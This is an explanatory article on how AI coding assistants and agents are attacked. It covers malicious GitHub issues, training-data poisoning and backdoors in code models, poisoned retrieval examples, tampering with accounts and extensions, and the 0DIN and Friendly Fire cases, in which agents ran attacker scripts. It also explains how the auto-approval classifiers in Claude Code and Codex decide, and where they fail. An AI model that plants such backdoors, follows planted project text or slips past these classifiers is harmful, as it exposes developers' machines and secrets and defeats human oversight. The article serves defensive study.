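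A blog post about the study, also titled *IssueTrojanBench* (2026), gives the rate by model as 84.8% for GPT-5.3 Codex, 73.6% for GPT-5.4 and 41.1% for Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet blocked every attempt to leave a script behind or exhaust the machine's resources, but it complied with 83.3% of the requests to install a package and 69.4% of those to change settings. Similarly, the earlier Claude model in the study by Peng and colleagues firmly resisted actions that looked destructive but showed little resistance to those that looked like routine maintenance.

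According to Singh and colleagues, nearly all the refusals came from the models, and the agents' own safeguards added little. A team that switches models in the same agent could therefore lose much of its protection without changing any security setting.

The 4,176 runs covered a narrow range of cases. Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*, a catalogue entry on the study, notes that all 696 malicious versions came from six original issues in two Python projects, and that the agents received only one wording of the developer's request. It warns against using the results to rank vendors or estimate a rate for real-world issues. The 66.5% also can't be compared with the rates for vulnerable patches, because it counts the agent's actions whether or not it produced a patch.

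### Would a maintainer have merged the patch?

None of these studies measured how often maintainers would accept the unsafe patches. They evaluated the patches only with tests or automated checks, and used copies of projects rather than live ones. The nearest evidence comes from Przymus and colleagues, who asked an experienced developer and a security specialist to assess their bug reports. Both found the reports plausible at first glance, but on closer inspection judged that a person could have stopped most of them. A request to send secrets to an outside server was an obvious warning sign, but requests to undo a security fix were harder to recognise because developers sometimes reverse a change that caused problems.

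Maintainers with a long queue may not look that closely. Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala warn in *Trust but Verify?* (2026) that agents' changes can introduce security risks faster than human reviewers can handle them. An attacker can also afford many failed attempts. Przymus and colleagues put the cost of generating a report at about 0.03 cents, while the agent's attempt to fix the supposed bug cost 87 cents on average.

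A merged flaw would not always be useful to the attacker. In the reports Trad and colleagues built, the unsafe code takes its input from settings on the machine that runs the program. An outsider normally can't change those settings, so the attacker would need some other access first. Peng and colleagues didn't test whether anyone could exploit the patches their judge flagged.

The results may also not apply to the strongest current models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Sun and colleagues found that both models copied flaws from existing code, but did not test either with misleading bug reports. To estimate the danger in practice, researchers would have to mix unsafe patches from such models with genuine ones, give them to maintainers under a normal workload, and count how many unsafe patches the maintainers merged. They would need the maintainers' consent and a way to withdraw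 the unsafe patches before release.

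## Can the harmful pattern come from training data or retrieved examples?

A misleading name or bug report works only if it is in the assistant's context when the assistant writes the code. An attacker can also plant the harmful pattern earlier, in the code a model is trained on or in a library of examples the assistant retrieves from. Planting material in either place to change what the model produces is called poisoning.

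### A trigger in the prompt

Models that write code learn from huge collections of public code that nobody has checked line by line. Users often train a model further on a smaller set of examples, a step called fine-tuning. At either stage, an attacker may be able to add examples that teach the model to suggest unsafe code in situations the attacker chooses and behave normally otherwise.

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. A developer begins a function that displays a web page. A clean model suggests the web framework's own display function, which makes visitors' text safe. A poisoned model suggests a function that does nearly the same job but lacks this protection, leaving the site open to cross-site scripting. Both versions run, and a casual reader would see nothing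 wrong with either.

Some poisoned models make the unsafe suggestion whenever the task comes up. Others have a backdoor and make it only when the prompt also contains a trigger. In *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2025) point out that the attacker can't count on anyone typing a special phrase, because the person using the model is the victim. The attacker therefore picks a trigger that the victims' files already contain, such as a company's standard licence notice, and this choice determines who receives the unsafe code.

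A backdoor of this kind is similar to a logic bomb, and someone who tests the model without the files that trigger the backdoor will see only ordinary suggestions. Unlike the condition in Davis Lu's kill switch, which was written in readable source code, a model's condition is spread across billions of numbers that nobody can read the way they can read code. The model also only suggests the vulnerable code. Once a developer accepts it, the finished program is vulnerable for everyone who uses it and contains no trigger.

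### What data cleaning missed

The earliest attacks on code models put unsafe code openly into the training data, so static analysis could find and remove it. *TROJANPUZZLE* (Aghakhani, Manoel and colleagues, first released in January 2023) showed with models of two sizes that planted examples could survive both static analysis and signature-based filters, which look for fixed patterns found in known bad code. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used an attack called CodeBreaker to show that static analysers and the AI checkers of the time could miss both the planted examples and the unsafe suggestions that resulted.

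AI checkers have improved a great deal since then. Yan, Arora and colleagues assembled 300 pieces of vulnerable code disguised in the style of CodeBreaker. GPT-4 detected between 12% and 67% of them, depending on the disguise and on whether the prompt named the weakness to look for. GPT-5 mini detected 95% to 100%, and GPT-5.4 89% to 100%. However, the test did not measure false alarms. All 300 samples were vulnerable, so a checker that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

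The same team built CodeScan, a tool that examines a finished model without needing its training data or the trigger. It gives the model ordinary unfinished programs, tries many beginnings for the missing code, and checks whether the model keeps continuing with the same structure. A poisoned model tends to complete the planted pattern once it has the beginning, even if the trigger is absent. Normal code is repetitive too, so another language model then judges whether the repeated structure is vulnerable. An earlier scanner, designed for general language models, checked only for repetition and raised false alarms on about 70% of the clean models.

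CodeScan was more than 97% accurate on 117 models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, and it wrongly flagged 7.4% of the clean ones. But the defender has to name the weakness in advance, so a model poisoned with a different one would pass. The main tests covered only three weaknesses.

Repairing a poisoned model may be harder than detecting one. Rubel and colleagues tried several defences and found that only fine-pruning helped much. Fine-pruning removes parts of the network that clean inputs hardly use, then retrains the rest.

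### How many planted documents it takes

If an attacker had to control a fixed share of a model's training text, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data. The documents taught a model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

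A hundred planted documents were too few, but 250 were enough for models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the planted text was 0.00016% of the total. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the attack's success again depended on the number of planted examples and hardly on their share of the data.

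Writing gibberish is much simpler than writing a working function with one protection missing. Anthropic chose gibberish partly because researchers can measure it directly, whereas they can reliably measure vulnerable code only after further training. The company says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or for backdoors in code, which earlier research found harder to implant. It also considers getting chosen documents into a training set a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents needed. Still, the finding means a developer can't assume that a vast training set will make a small amount of poisoned data harmless.

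### Clean data can make poison work

Extra clean data made little difference in that study, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding clean data made otherwise ineffective poison work. In one experiment, they told a model to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts containing a particular name. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model, Qwen3-8B, never answered in German after training on these lists alone. When the team added 100,000 ordinary lists without the name to the training data, the trained model answered 72% of prompts containing the name in German, and none of the others.

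The likely explanation is that the 5,000 lists always combined the task with the name, so the model had no way to tell which of them went with German. It attributed the behaviour to the task, which doesn't come up in normal conversation. The ordinary lists showed the same task without the behaviour, which left the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simplified formula for the share of the behaviour that appears when the trigger is present:

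L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent the model's initial resistance to linking the behaviour with the task and with the trigger, respectively, and c is much larger than a. With the paper's values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% without clean data and about 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. The team picked those values to illustrate the shape of the effect, so the results' closeness to the measured 0% and 72% is little evidence that the formula is right. The formula also doesn't explain why enough poisoned examples sometimes worked without any clean data.

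The team obtained similar results with a 19th-century persona, and a weaker effect with misaligned (harmful or hostile) answers. With the trigger present, the rate of misaligned answers was 6.7% after training on poison alone and 15.7% after training on the mixture, compared with 4.3% before training. A prompt that only resembled the trigger also produced some of the behaviour, which could not happen with a logic bomb because it requires an exact condition.

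None of the planted behaviours was insecure code. Apart from a small image classifier, the experiments only fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-8B and the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Even so, they show that a company could train a test model on each new batch of data, accept a batch because nothing went wrong, and still create a backdoor when it mixes that batch with the rest.

### Poisoned examples that the assistant looks up

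Some assistants look up example code while answering, a method called retrieval. Their operator first collects code in a knowledge base, often from public repositories and datasets. The system converts each entry into a list of numbers, and entries with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the developer's request, finds the entries with the closest lists, and may use another model to rank them. It then adds the top few to the context the assistant uses to write its answer. An attacker who gets an entry into the knowledge base can influence that answer without changing the model.

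In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) tested an attack that plants one vulnerable example per coding task. The attacker has no access to the victim's system, but guesses which tasks developers will request and publishes the examples in a public source. The attack can work only if the victim later copies that source into the knowledge base. The team added 85 such examples, covering ten types of weakness in Java and C, to 12,053 harmless entries, then requested the 85 matching tasks. For every task, the planted example was among the three entries that the system passed to the model.

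| Model | Vulnerable answers | With the CodeGuarder defence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68 of 85 (80%) | 34 of 85 (40%) |
| Code Llama 13B | 79 of 85 (93%) | 60 of 85 (71%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 68 of 85 (80%) | 51 of 85 (60%) |

CodeGuarder adds relevant security advice to the prompt. With CodeGuarder in use, 84 of the 85 planted examples still reached Code Llama, so any benefit had to come from the model following the advice instead of the example.

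Some of the vulnerable answers would have occurred anyway. When the researchers replaced the planted examples with safe versions, Code Llama still produced the weakness in 25 of 85 cases. They don't give this baseline for the other two models. The rates also depend on which language model judged the answers. When a weaker judge assessed the same answers from Qwen, the rate without the defense rose from 80% to 100%, and the rate with the defense rose from 40% to 61%.

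The largest uncertainty is whether an attacker could predict the requests. Rewording them made almost no difference, with 78 successes for Code Llama instead of 79. But when the team tried 50 tasks it had not planned for, a planted example reached the model only eight times, and six of the resulting answers were vulnerable. An attacker would do best with common tasks that many developers request in similar terms. The evidence is also limited to three small models, of which only Qwen 3.5 is recent. Stronger models might repair a bad example more often, although Sun and colleagues found that even leading agents copied flaws from similar code in a project.

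Unlike a renamed variable, these planted examples contain the vulnerability itself, so a maintainer who scans the knowledge base could find it. Removing comments would not be enough to stop the attack, which still succeeded against Code Llama in 77 cases when the team left out comments that falsely described the code as safe.

### Interfering with the conversation

An attacker with access to the victim's account or browser doesn't need to poison training data or retrieved examples. In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested two such attacks on people who use ChatGPT to write code. In the first, the attacker uses a stolen ChatGPT account to change the standing instructions that the service adds to every request. In the second, a malicious browser extension changes the code that the victim receives. The first attack used GPT-4o, and the second used the attacker's own small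 model, Llama 3.2 3B. Together, the two attacks could introduce 13 classes of weakness.

GPT-4o is now an old model, but the result about people is more lasting. A laboratory study tested 21 participants, mostly graduate students with formal security training. In the account group, 7 of 8 submitted code with both planted flaws, and in the extension group, 10 of 13 missed both. Only two participants reported anything odd, and neither recognised an attack. Most said they had considered that the model might make mistakes, but 13 rarely or never considered that its output might be malicious. The groups are too small for precise rates, and the participants worked on set tasks without the colleagues and automated checks that a company might have.

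Ryu and colleagues found that, as of June 2025, ChatGPT sent no alert when someone changed the standing instructions, even from another continent. They suggest, but did not test, sending an alert, displaying the instructions on the main screen, and requiring a physical device such as a phone to change them. The device requirement would not protect against a malicious extension.

### Access, duration and detection

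| Route | What the attacker must control | How long it lasts | Who could notice the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Material that a model developer collects | Potentially as long as the model is in use | The developer, or a customer who scans the model |
| Retrieved examples | An entry in a source that the victim copies | Until someone deletes the entry | Whoever maintains the knowledge base |
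| Account or browser | The victim's login or a browser extension | Until someone resets the account or removes the extension | The victim or the service provider |

Poisoned training data can affect the most people because one model may serve many companies, but the attacker has the least control over the result. The attacker may never learn whether a model developer collected the poisoned data, and can't change the planted flaw after training. An attacker who controls a victim's account or extension reaches only that victim but, as Ryu and colleagues note, can switch to another vulnerability at any time.

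How long a backdoor survives further training is uncertain. Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on only clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, and how quickly depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They tried only three mixtures, however, and declined to draw a general rule. The result may not apply to vulnerable code, or to the much longer training of commercial models.

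A poisoned knowledge base is easier to repair than a model trained on poisoned data, because the assistant's model is unchanged and deleting the poisoned entry protects all later answers. The same is true of a misleading name in a shared project file. Deleting either one doesn't fix vulnerable code that developers have already accepted.

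## How does an agent come to run harmful code from a repository that looks clean?

Besides writing vulnerable code, a coding agent may run a harmful program. Two demonstrations from the summer of 2026 show how a series of sensible steps can lead an agent to do this. In both, the user made an ordinary request, and the repository contained no openly harmful instructions.

### A failed set-up step

The first demonstration comes from 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty platform for generative AI, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws (The Decoder, *Claude Code runs a GitHub repo's hidden malware without verification*). *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a developer who downloads an unfamiliar project and asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to get it running.

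The agent reads the project's set-up notes and installs the packages they list. When it tries to start the program, it gets an error message that names a one-time set-up step. The agent carries out that step, which starts a script that looks up a setting on the internet and executes the answer as a command. The attacker controls the setting, and the command gives the attacker a live connection to the developer's computer and any access keys stored in the developer's working environment.

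Each step the agent takes is normal. People write set-up notes so that others will follow them, many programs won't start until someone has configured them, and a well-written error message includes the fix. An agent that wouldn't try a documented fix would be of little use. In Hall and Engelbrecht's account, Claude Code "decided to fix an error" and never decided to let an attacker in.

They attribute the attack's success to the way it spreads its parts across systems that nobody examines together. Each observer has a piece of the evidence, and each piece looks routine:

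| Observer | What is visible | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Someone checking the repository | A script that looks up a setting | The setting itself, which is stored elsewhere |
| Someone monitoring the network | An ordinary look-up | What the script does with the answer |
| The agent | An error and its documented remedy | The command that the script will receive |
| The developer | A few routine progress messages | The steps behind those messages |

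The attacker can also replace the command at any time without changing the repository, so checking the files once doesn't establish what they will do later.

Hall and Engelbrecht are right that nobody could find the harmful command by reading the repository, but they go too far in describing the repository as free of malicious code. It contains a script that executes whatever an outsider sends, and a reviewer who understood the script would have reason to object to it, regardless of the setting's value at the time. Their account also omits the model, the approval settings and the number of attempts, so it shows that the sequence can work but not how often it does.

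An agent follows the notes faster than a person would, so the developer doesn't get a chance to wonder why an unknown project needs to fetch anything. Hall and Engelbrecht propose that agents show what a set-up command will run, including the contents of any script it starts and anything that script fetches. For this to be reliable, the agent would have to run the exact copy it had shown, because the attacker could change the setting in between.

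### A security check that was the attack

In the second demonstration, the user already doubts the code. The AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, published this attack, called Friendly Fire, on 8 July 2026. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf asked agents to test an outside library for security faults, a job AI companies advertise these tools for.

They added their own files to a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates. The official library was not involved. The copy's altered documentation recommended a script as the project's usual security check, and the script started a harmful program.

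The attack worked on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Both agents were in an automatic approval mode, in which a model, not a person, decides whether a command may run. The researchers otherwise left the tools as installed. They wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other three models without changes.

The agents read the documentation, but before following it they inspected the script and the program and judged both to be safe. They then ran them without asking the user. This was a plausible way to do the job, because the user had asked for security testing and the project appeared to come with a security test. A human tester might also start with a project's own checks.

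In some runs, the agent found reasons to distrust the program and ran it anyway. Sonnet 5 sometimes noticed that files did not belong to the official library, and Opus 4.8 sometimes noticed a mismatch between the program and the material supplied with it. The user had asked for a security review, so the agent should have reported an unexplained program in a well-known library before doing anything else with it, even though such discrepancies can have innocent explanations, such as a modified copy or an outdated file.

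The researchers also asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 whether the source code contained any prompt injection attempts, and neither model found one. The documentation never told the agent to ignore its user. It only made a recommendation that was dangerous to follow. According to AI Now, Claude Code had stopped a much more direct attempt, in which a library's maintainer told agents to delete code.

AI Now reports that it repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but gives no success rate, so the attack could have worked most of the time or far less often. The researchers stopped once the program had run and did not try to gain wider access to the computer or move on to others.

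An attacker would first have to get the files into a library. AI Now considers both a hostile maintainer adding them and an outsider compromising the project. Some companies update their libraries automatically, and if one of them also had an agent inspect every update, the inspection could set off the attack.

### A request, a trusted text and permission to act

Both attacks depend on a user request that gives the agent a goal, project text that suggests a way to reach it, and tool settings that let the agent follow the suggestion. In the 0DIN case, the goal was a working program, and the suggestion came from an error message. In Friendly Fire, the goal was a security review, and the documentation suggested a checking tool.

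The planted text does little without a suitable request, since an agent asked to fix a typo has no reason to run a security check. The agent must also believe the text. If it treated everything in an unfamiliar project as unverified, it could test the library with tools from outside the project. If it could read files but not execute them, the worst immediate result would be a bad recommendation to the user.

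Prompt injection usually directs a model away from the user's task, but in these cases the text directs it towards that task. The user wants the project to run, or the library to be checked, and would object only to how the agent does it. A safeguard that checks whether an action serves the user's request may therefore fail to flag the harmful action.

An attack through ordinary documentation also gives the user less warning than some other attacks. AI Now points out that Friendly Fire doesn't need configuration files that can run commands automatically, and so doesn't trigger Claude Code's prompt asking whether the user trusts a folder.

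### How automatic approval modes decide

By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and many stopped paying close attention. Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, lets models make most of these decisions.

As described in March, auto mode checks both what the agent reads and what it does. A detector scans files, web pages and command output before they reach the agent. If something resembles an attempt to take control of the agent, the detector adds a warning and tells the agent to focus on the user's request.

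Actions then go through up to three levels. Reading and searching files needs no further check, and neither does editing files inside the project, because the developer can review those edits later. Shell commands and other riskier actions go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each one. It first makes a quick decision that is biased towards blocking, then reasons at more length only about the actions it would block.

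The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files it has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they couldn't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the file contents so that text planted in them couldn't influence it. In the company's example, a file contains instructions for the agent to send secret settings to an outside address. The classifier doesn't receive the file, but it can still block the action because sending secrets to an outside address is suspicious whatever the reason.

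In Friendly Fire, the agent's action appears to match the request, since the user has asked for security testing and the agent proposes to run the project's security check. As Anthropic described the classifier, it isn't given the files that contain the evidence of danger. It can evaluate a script that the agent has just written, because writing it is one of the agent's actions, but the attacker's script was already in the project.

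One of the default rules blocks the agent from running code copied from outside repositories, but the classifier also treats the user's working repository as trusted, and a library downloaded for inspection may be that repository. AI Now does not report what the classifier decided or why, so this explanation of the failure is an inference from the published design.

Anthropic's early error rates for the classifier cover different dangers. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Friendly Fire presents the opposite problem, because the user clearly asked for a security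 test and the danger is hidden.

Codex's equivalent, Auto-review, steps in at a different point, when Codex tries to act outside its sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Codex normally works inside the sandbox and can act freely there. For actions outside it, a separate agent considers the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effect, then approves or refuses. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720, and Codex had to stop and ask the user in only three cases.

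In artificial tests, Auto-review refused 99.3% of prompt injections that aimed to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. But OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee, and add that it will approve some risky actions if the user explicitly requested them. A user who sincerely asks for security testing might therefore help an attacker whose program passes for a testing tool.

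### Could a better model solve the problem?

Milanov and Khlaaf argue that changing the model itself cannot fix the weakness. In its summary of their work, the AI Now Institute attributes this to language models' inability to distinguish untrusted data from safe instructions, which it calls a limit of their architecture. The institute advises against giving untrusted material to an agent that can execute arbitrary code or reach critical systems, and it considers such agents unfit for national security and other safety-critical work.

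Their best evidence is that one attack worked unchanged on four models from two companies. Roey Eliyahu, the head of Salt Security, draws the same conclusion in ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity* and calls the weakness a structural property of these agents.

The result shows that several leading models of mid-2026 shared a weakness, but without success rates it isn't clear whether Opus 4.8 fell for the attack as often as Sonnet 4.6. The result also doesn't show whether the weakness is permanent, and the runs in which a model noticed a discrepancy are evidence for both sides. Noticing did not protect the user, but it gave the model grounds to stop, and training could change how models respond to such grounds. AI Now replies that an attacker could refine the attack until there was less to notice.

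The diagnosis is also incomplete. A model that could separate instructions from data perfectly would read the documentation as a claim that the project uses a certain script for security checks. It might still run the script, because the claim is relevant to its task. Its mistake would be to believe a source whose honesty was in question. People also make this kind of mistake in judging evidence, and such judgement can improve gradually. Better judgement would make successful attacks rarer without ruling them out, so AI Now's warning still applies where a single failure would be a disaster.

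In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agrees that a model update cannot solve the problem, but denies that this rules out using AI for defensive work. He blames a common arrangement in which one process handles untrusted data, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier to protect it.

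His argument fits the two demonstrations well, because a team can take away an agent's permission to execute code without perfecting its judgement. An agent that can only read a library can still report many of its faults, though some security testing requires running the code. AI Now's advice about untrusted material also depends on what the agent can do, so in practice the two positions are closer than AI Now's verdict on critical systems suggests.

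### Later versions

When AI Now published its attack, users had to switch on either company's automatic mode themselves, as The Hacker News noted. It also reported no known use of the attack outside the laboratory and warned that the researchers had tested only certain software versions, so users could not assume newer ones were safe. Five weeks later, on 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans.

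Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an evaluation the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% with full access.

Auto mode explains little of Claude's result. With its protections off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the models themselves resisted nearly all of them. This is evidence against the view that work on models achieves little, at least for the kinds of attack in the evaluation.

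Those attacks may have had little in common with Friendly Fire. The scenarios gave agents browser tools and counted an attack as successful if it led to harm such as stolen data, financial fraud or phishing. Anthropic does not mention Friendly Fire or the 0DIN case among them. Sonnet 5 is the most useful comparison because both teams tested it in auto mode. AI Now's attack worked on it in versions of Claude Code up to 2.1.199, while Trajectory Labs recorded no successes in version 2.1.205. The simpler explanation for the difference is that the two teams tested different things. Anthropic may instead have fixed something between those versions, but it has not announced such a fix.

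In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) doubted that the evaluation settled the matter and asked for more independent confirmation. He described a case close to 0DIN's, in which a project's instructions say that a harmful package must be installed before running the tests. He could not see how any version of auto mode would protect against that.

Later evidence supports his caution. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Johann Rehberger got Opus 5 in auto mode to run an attacker's code in 60% to 80% of attempts, in three sets of five runs. Fifteen runs are too few for a precise rate, but they show that Anthropic's figure of zero does not hold for every attack. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 0DIN demonstration or Friendly Fire on the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

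### Who has to prevent it?

AI Now says Friendly Fire fell outside both companies' policies for disclosing security flaws. It informed them anyway and offered to help them reproduce the attack. Neither company answered ITPro's request for comment or appears to have responded publicly since.

OpenAI has a separate reward programme for safety problems. OpenAI says the programme covers third-party text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful, if the attack works at least half the time. SecurityWeek lists Codex among the products covered. Friendly Fire might therefore have qualified, but AI Now would have had to show how often the attack works, and it did not publish a success rate.

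Anthropic leaves much of the responsibility with users. Its documentation makes them responsible for checking proposed code and commands before approving them. Under its bug bounty rules, users are also responsible if they turn on the mode that accepts file edits automatically and other software on the computer then runs an edited file. Anthropic does not count that result as a flaw in Claude Code.

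It is reasonable to expect users to check commands before approving them when they see each one. In auto mode, the classifier approves commands, and the user may not learn of a command until after it has run. When Rehberger reported his attack, Anthropic replied that the product was working as designed. The Next Web quotes his paraphrase of the reply, which describes auto mode as a convenience backed by "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee".

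## Why do scanners and tests miss attacks that lie in what code means?

Software teams used tools to find harmful code long before automatic approval modes existed, but all of these tools can miss an attack whose individual parts look legitimate. *TriggerScope* (Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a navigation app for soldiers. The app sends the user's position to a server and displays the shortest route, as it should. After a certain date, it asks the server for a long route instead, which could put the soldier in danger.

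### What each method examines

| Method | What it examines | What it finds in the navigation app |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Text or bytes that match known bad code | No match, because the app is new |
| Static analysis | The code's structure and the way data moves through it | The user's position goes to a server, as in any navigation app |
| Tests | Results on chosen inputs | The right route, on every date before the trigger |
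| Runtime monitoring | Files, network connections and other activity during use | The usual contact with the usual server, even after the trigger |

All four findings are accurate. To detect the attack, a tool would also need a rule that the app should always return the shortest route. Fratantonio and colleagues point out that even a tool that reached the hidden branch couldn't determine whether the branch's behaviour was malicious without a detailed specification, which seldom exists. A tester could catch this bomb by setting the clock forward and comparing the result with the shortest route, but would need a reason to do both.

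Making a tool flag more code doesn't give it the information it lacks. Fratantonio and colleagues tried FlowDroid, a static analyser that traces sensitive data, on apps with and without logic bombs. It flagged 69% of the harmless apps, because ordinary apps send sensitive data too, and it still missed two of the nine malicious apps it could finish analysing. FlowDroid wasn't designed to find malware, so the result reflects a mismatch between tool and task more than a defect.

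### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, any non-trivial question about the program's behaviour. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, such as whether a program ever deletes a file. Rice's proof does not apply to whether the source code contains the word *delete*, because that question is about the program's text, and a simple search can answer it.

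The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever finishes. No procedure can do this for every program. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for file deletion. They could take any program P and write a new program that simulates P without letting it touch real files, then deletes a file if the simulation ends. The new program deletes a file exactly when P finishes, so checking it would also determine whether P finishes. No procedure can do that for every P, so a perfect checker can't exist.

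A detection tool can still be right about most programs without being right about all of them. It can also reject every program that it can't prove safe, though it will then reject some harmless ones. Programmers can make such proofs easier to find by working in a restricted language.

*Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes a tool that checks for logic bombs in programs for the controllers that run industrial plants. A controller repeats a short cycle in which it reads its sensors, does calculations and sets its outputs. Because the cycle is regular, the tool can often prove that a safety rule holds in every cycle, however long the machine runs. On a public set of 60 programs, it detected all 30 logic bombs and found an input that would set off each one. It proved 29 of the 30 harmless programs safe and reached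 no verdict on the other.

The tool did less well on harder programs. It detected 149 of 150 bombs in a set of programs for a water-treatment plant, but only 73 of 150 in a later version of the set, where some bombs used arithmetic that the tool couldn't solve in time. To read these programs, it had to approximate some of their instructions, which weakens its guarantee. In its strict mode, which doesn't approximate, it detected 75 of the 150 bombs in the earlier version.

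Even a valid proof covers only the harms somebody has described. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that a bomb would pass if it let the controller finish its cycle and broke none of the stated rules. The navigation app would also pass unless someone had written a rule about route length.

### A date that tests seldom reach

Suppose a harmful branch runs on only one date in 3,650, or about ten years, and each test uses a date chosen at random. A single test misses the branch with probability 1 − 1/3650. The chance that at least one of 1,000 independent tests reaches it is

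1 − (1 − 1/3650)^1000 ≈ 0.24

or about 24%. Testers would need roughly 10,900 random tests for a 95% chance. If the branch also required one particular account out of 1,000, the chance of reaching it in 1,000 tests would fall to about 0.03%.

A tester who suspected that the trigger was a date could try all 3,650 dates in order and be certain of reaching the branch. Usually, though, the tester doesn't know which condition triggers the code. Davis Lu's kill switch depended on the status of his account, which testers would have had little reason to change during ordinary tests of the software.

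Symbolic execution can find a trigger without guessing inputs. It treats an input, such as the date, as an unknown. At each branch, it records the condition for taking each path, then solves for an input that reaches the code in question. But the number of possible paths grows very quickly with the number of branches, and some conditions are too hard to solve.

Language models can reduce both problems. *Symbolon* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a model to rewrite programs into forms that are easier to analyse, even if the rewriting changed what they did. It then ran the inputs found this way on the original programs, so a bad rewrite could waste time but not produce a false result. On 53 small programs that other researchers had built as logic-bomb puzzles, the method reached all the code in 50, compared with 12 for symbolic execution alone. On 32 real programs, it reached 3.69 times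 as many lines on average.

Reaching the code doesn't show whether it is malicious. In the navigation app, the method might produce a date that triggers the long route, but somebody would still have to recognise that the long route is wrong.

### Searching for the trigger

A logic bomb needs a narrow condition, so Fratantonio and colleagues built TriggerScope to search Android apps for conditions that compare the time, the phone's location or an incoming text message with a fixed value. The tool then checks whether the condition controls a sensitive operation, such as connecting to the internet.

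Each step reduced the false alarms. Among 9,313 apps from Google's store that the researchers treated as harmless, 14.88% contained a condition of the relevant kind. Keeping only the narrow conditions reduced this to 4.96%. Requiring a sensitive operation reduced it to 1.26%, and final filters reduced it to 0.38%, or 35 apps. Two of the 35 contained something like a backdoor. One let owners lock and unlock their phones by text message, but also accepted a fixed message that would unlock anyone's phone.

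TriggerScope also detected all 14 malicious apps in the study, but the sample was small, and a contractor had written 11 of the apps for a project of DARPA, the US military's research agency.

Other researchers could not reproduce the low false-alarm rate. Samhi and Bartel (2021), in *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*, couldn't obtain the original tool, so they wrote their own version from the published description. They ran it on 508,122 apps. It finished analysing about 80% of them and flagged 99,651. They used antivirus verdicts to decide which apps were malicious, and calculated a false-alarm rate of at least 17%.

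They could bring the rate down to about 0.3%, but only with drastic changes. One was to remove more than 90% of the operations that the tool treated as sensitive, after which it missed between 70% and 95% of malicious apps, up from 45.7%. Some of those apps may have contained no logic bomb for the tool to find, so these figures probably overstate its failures.

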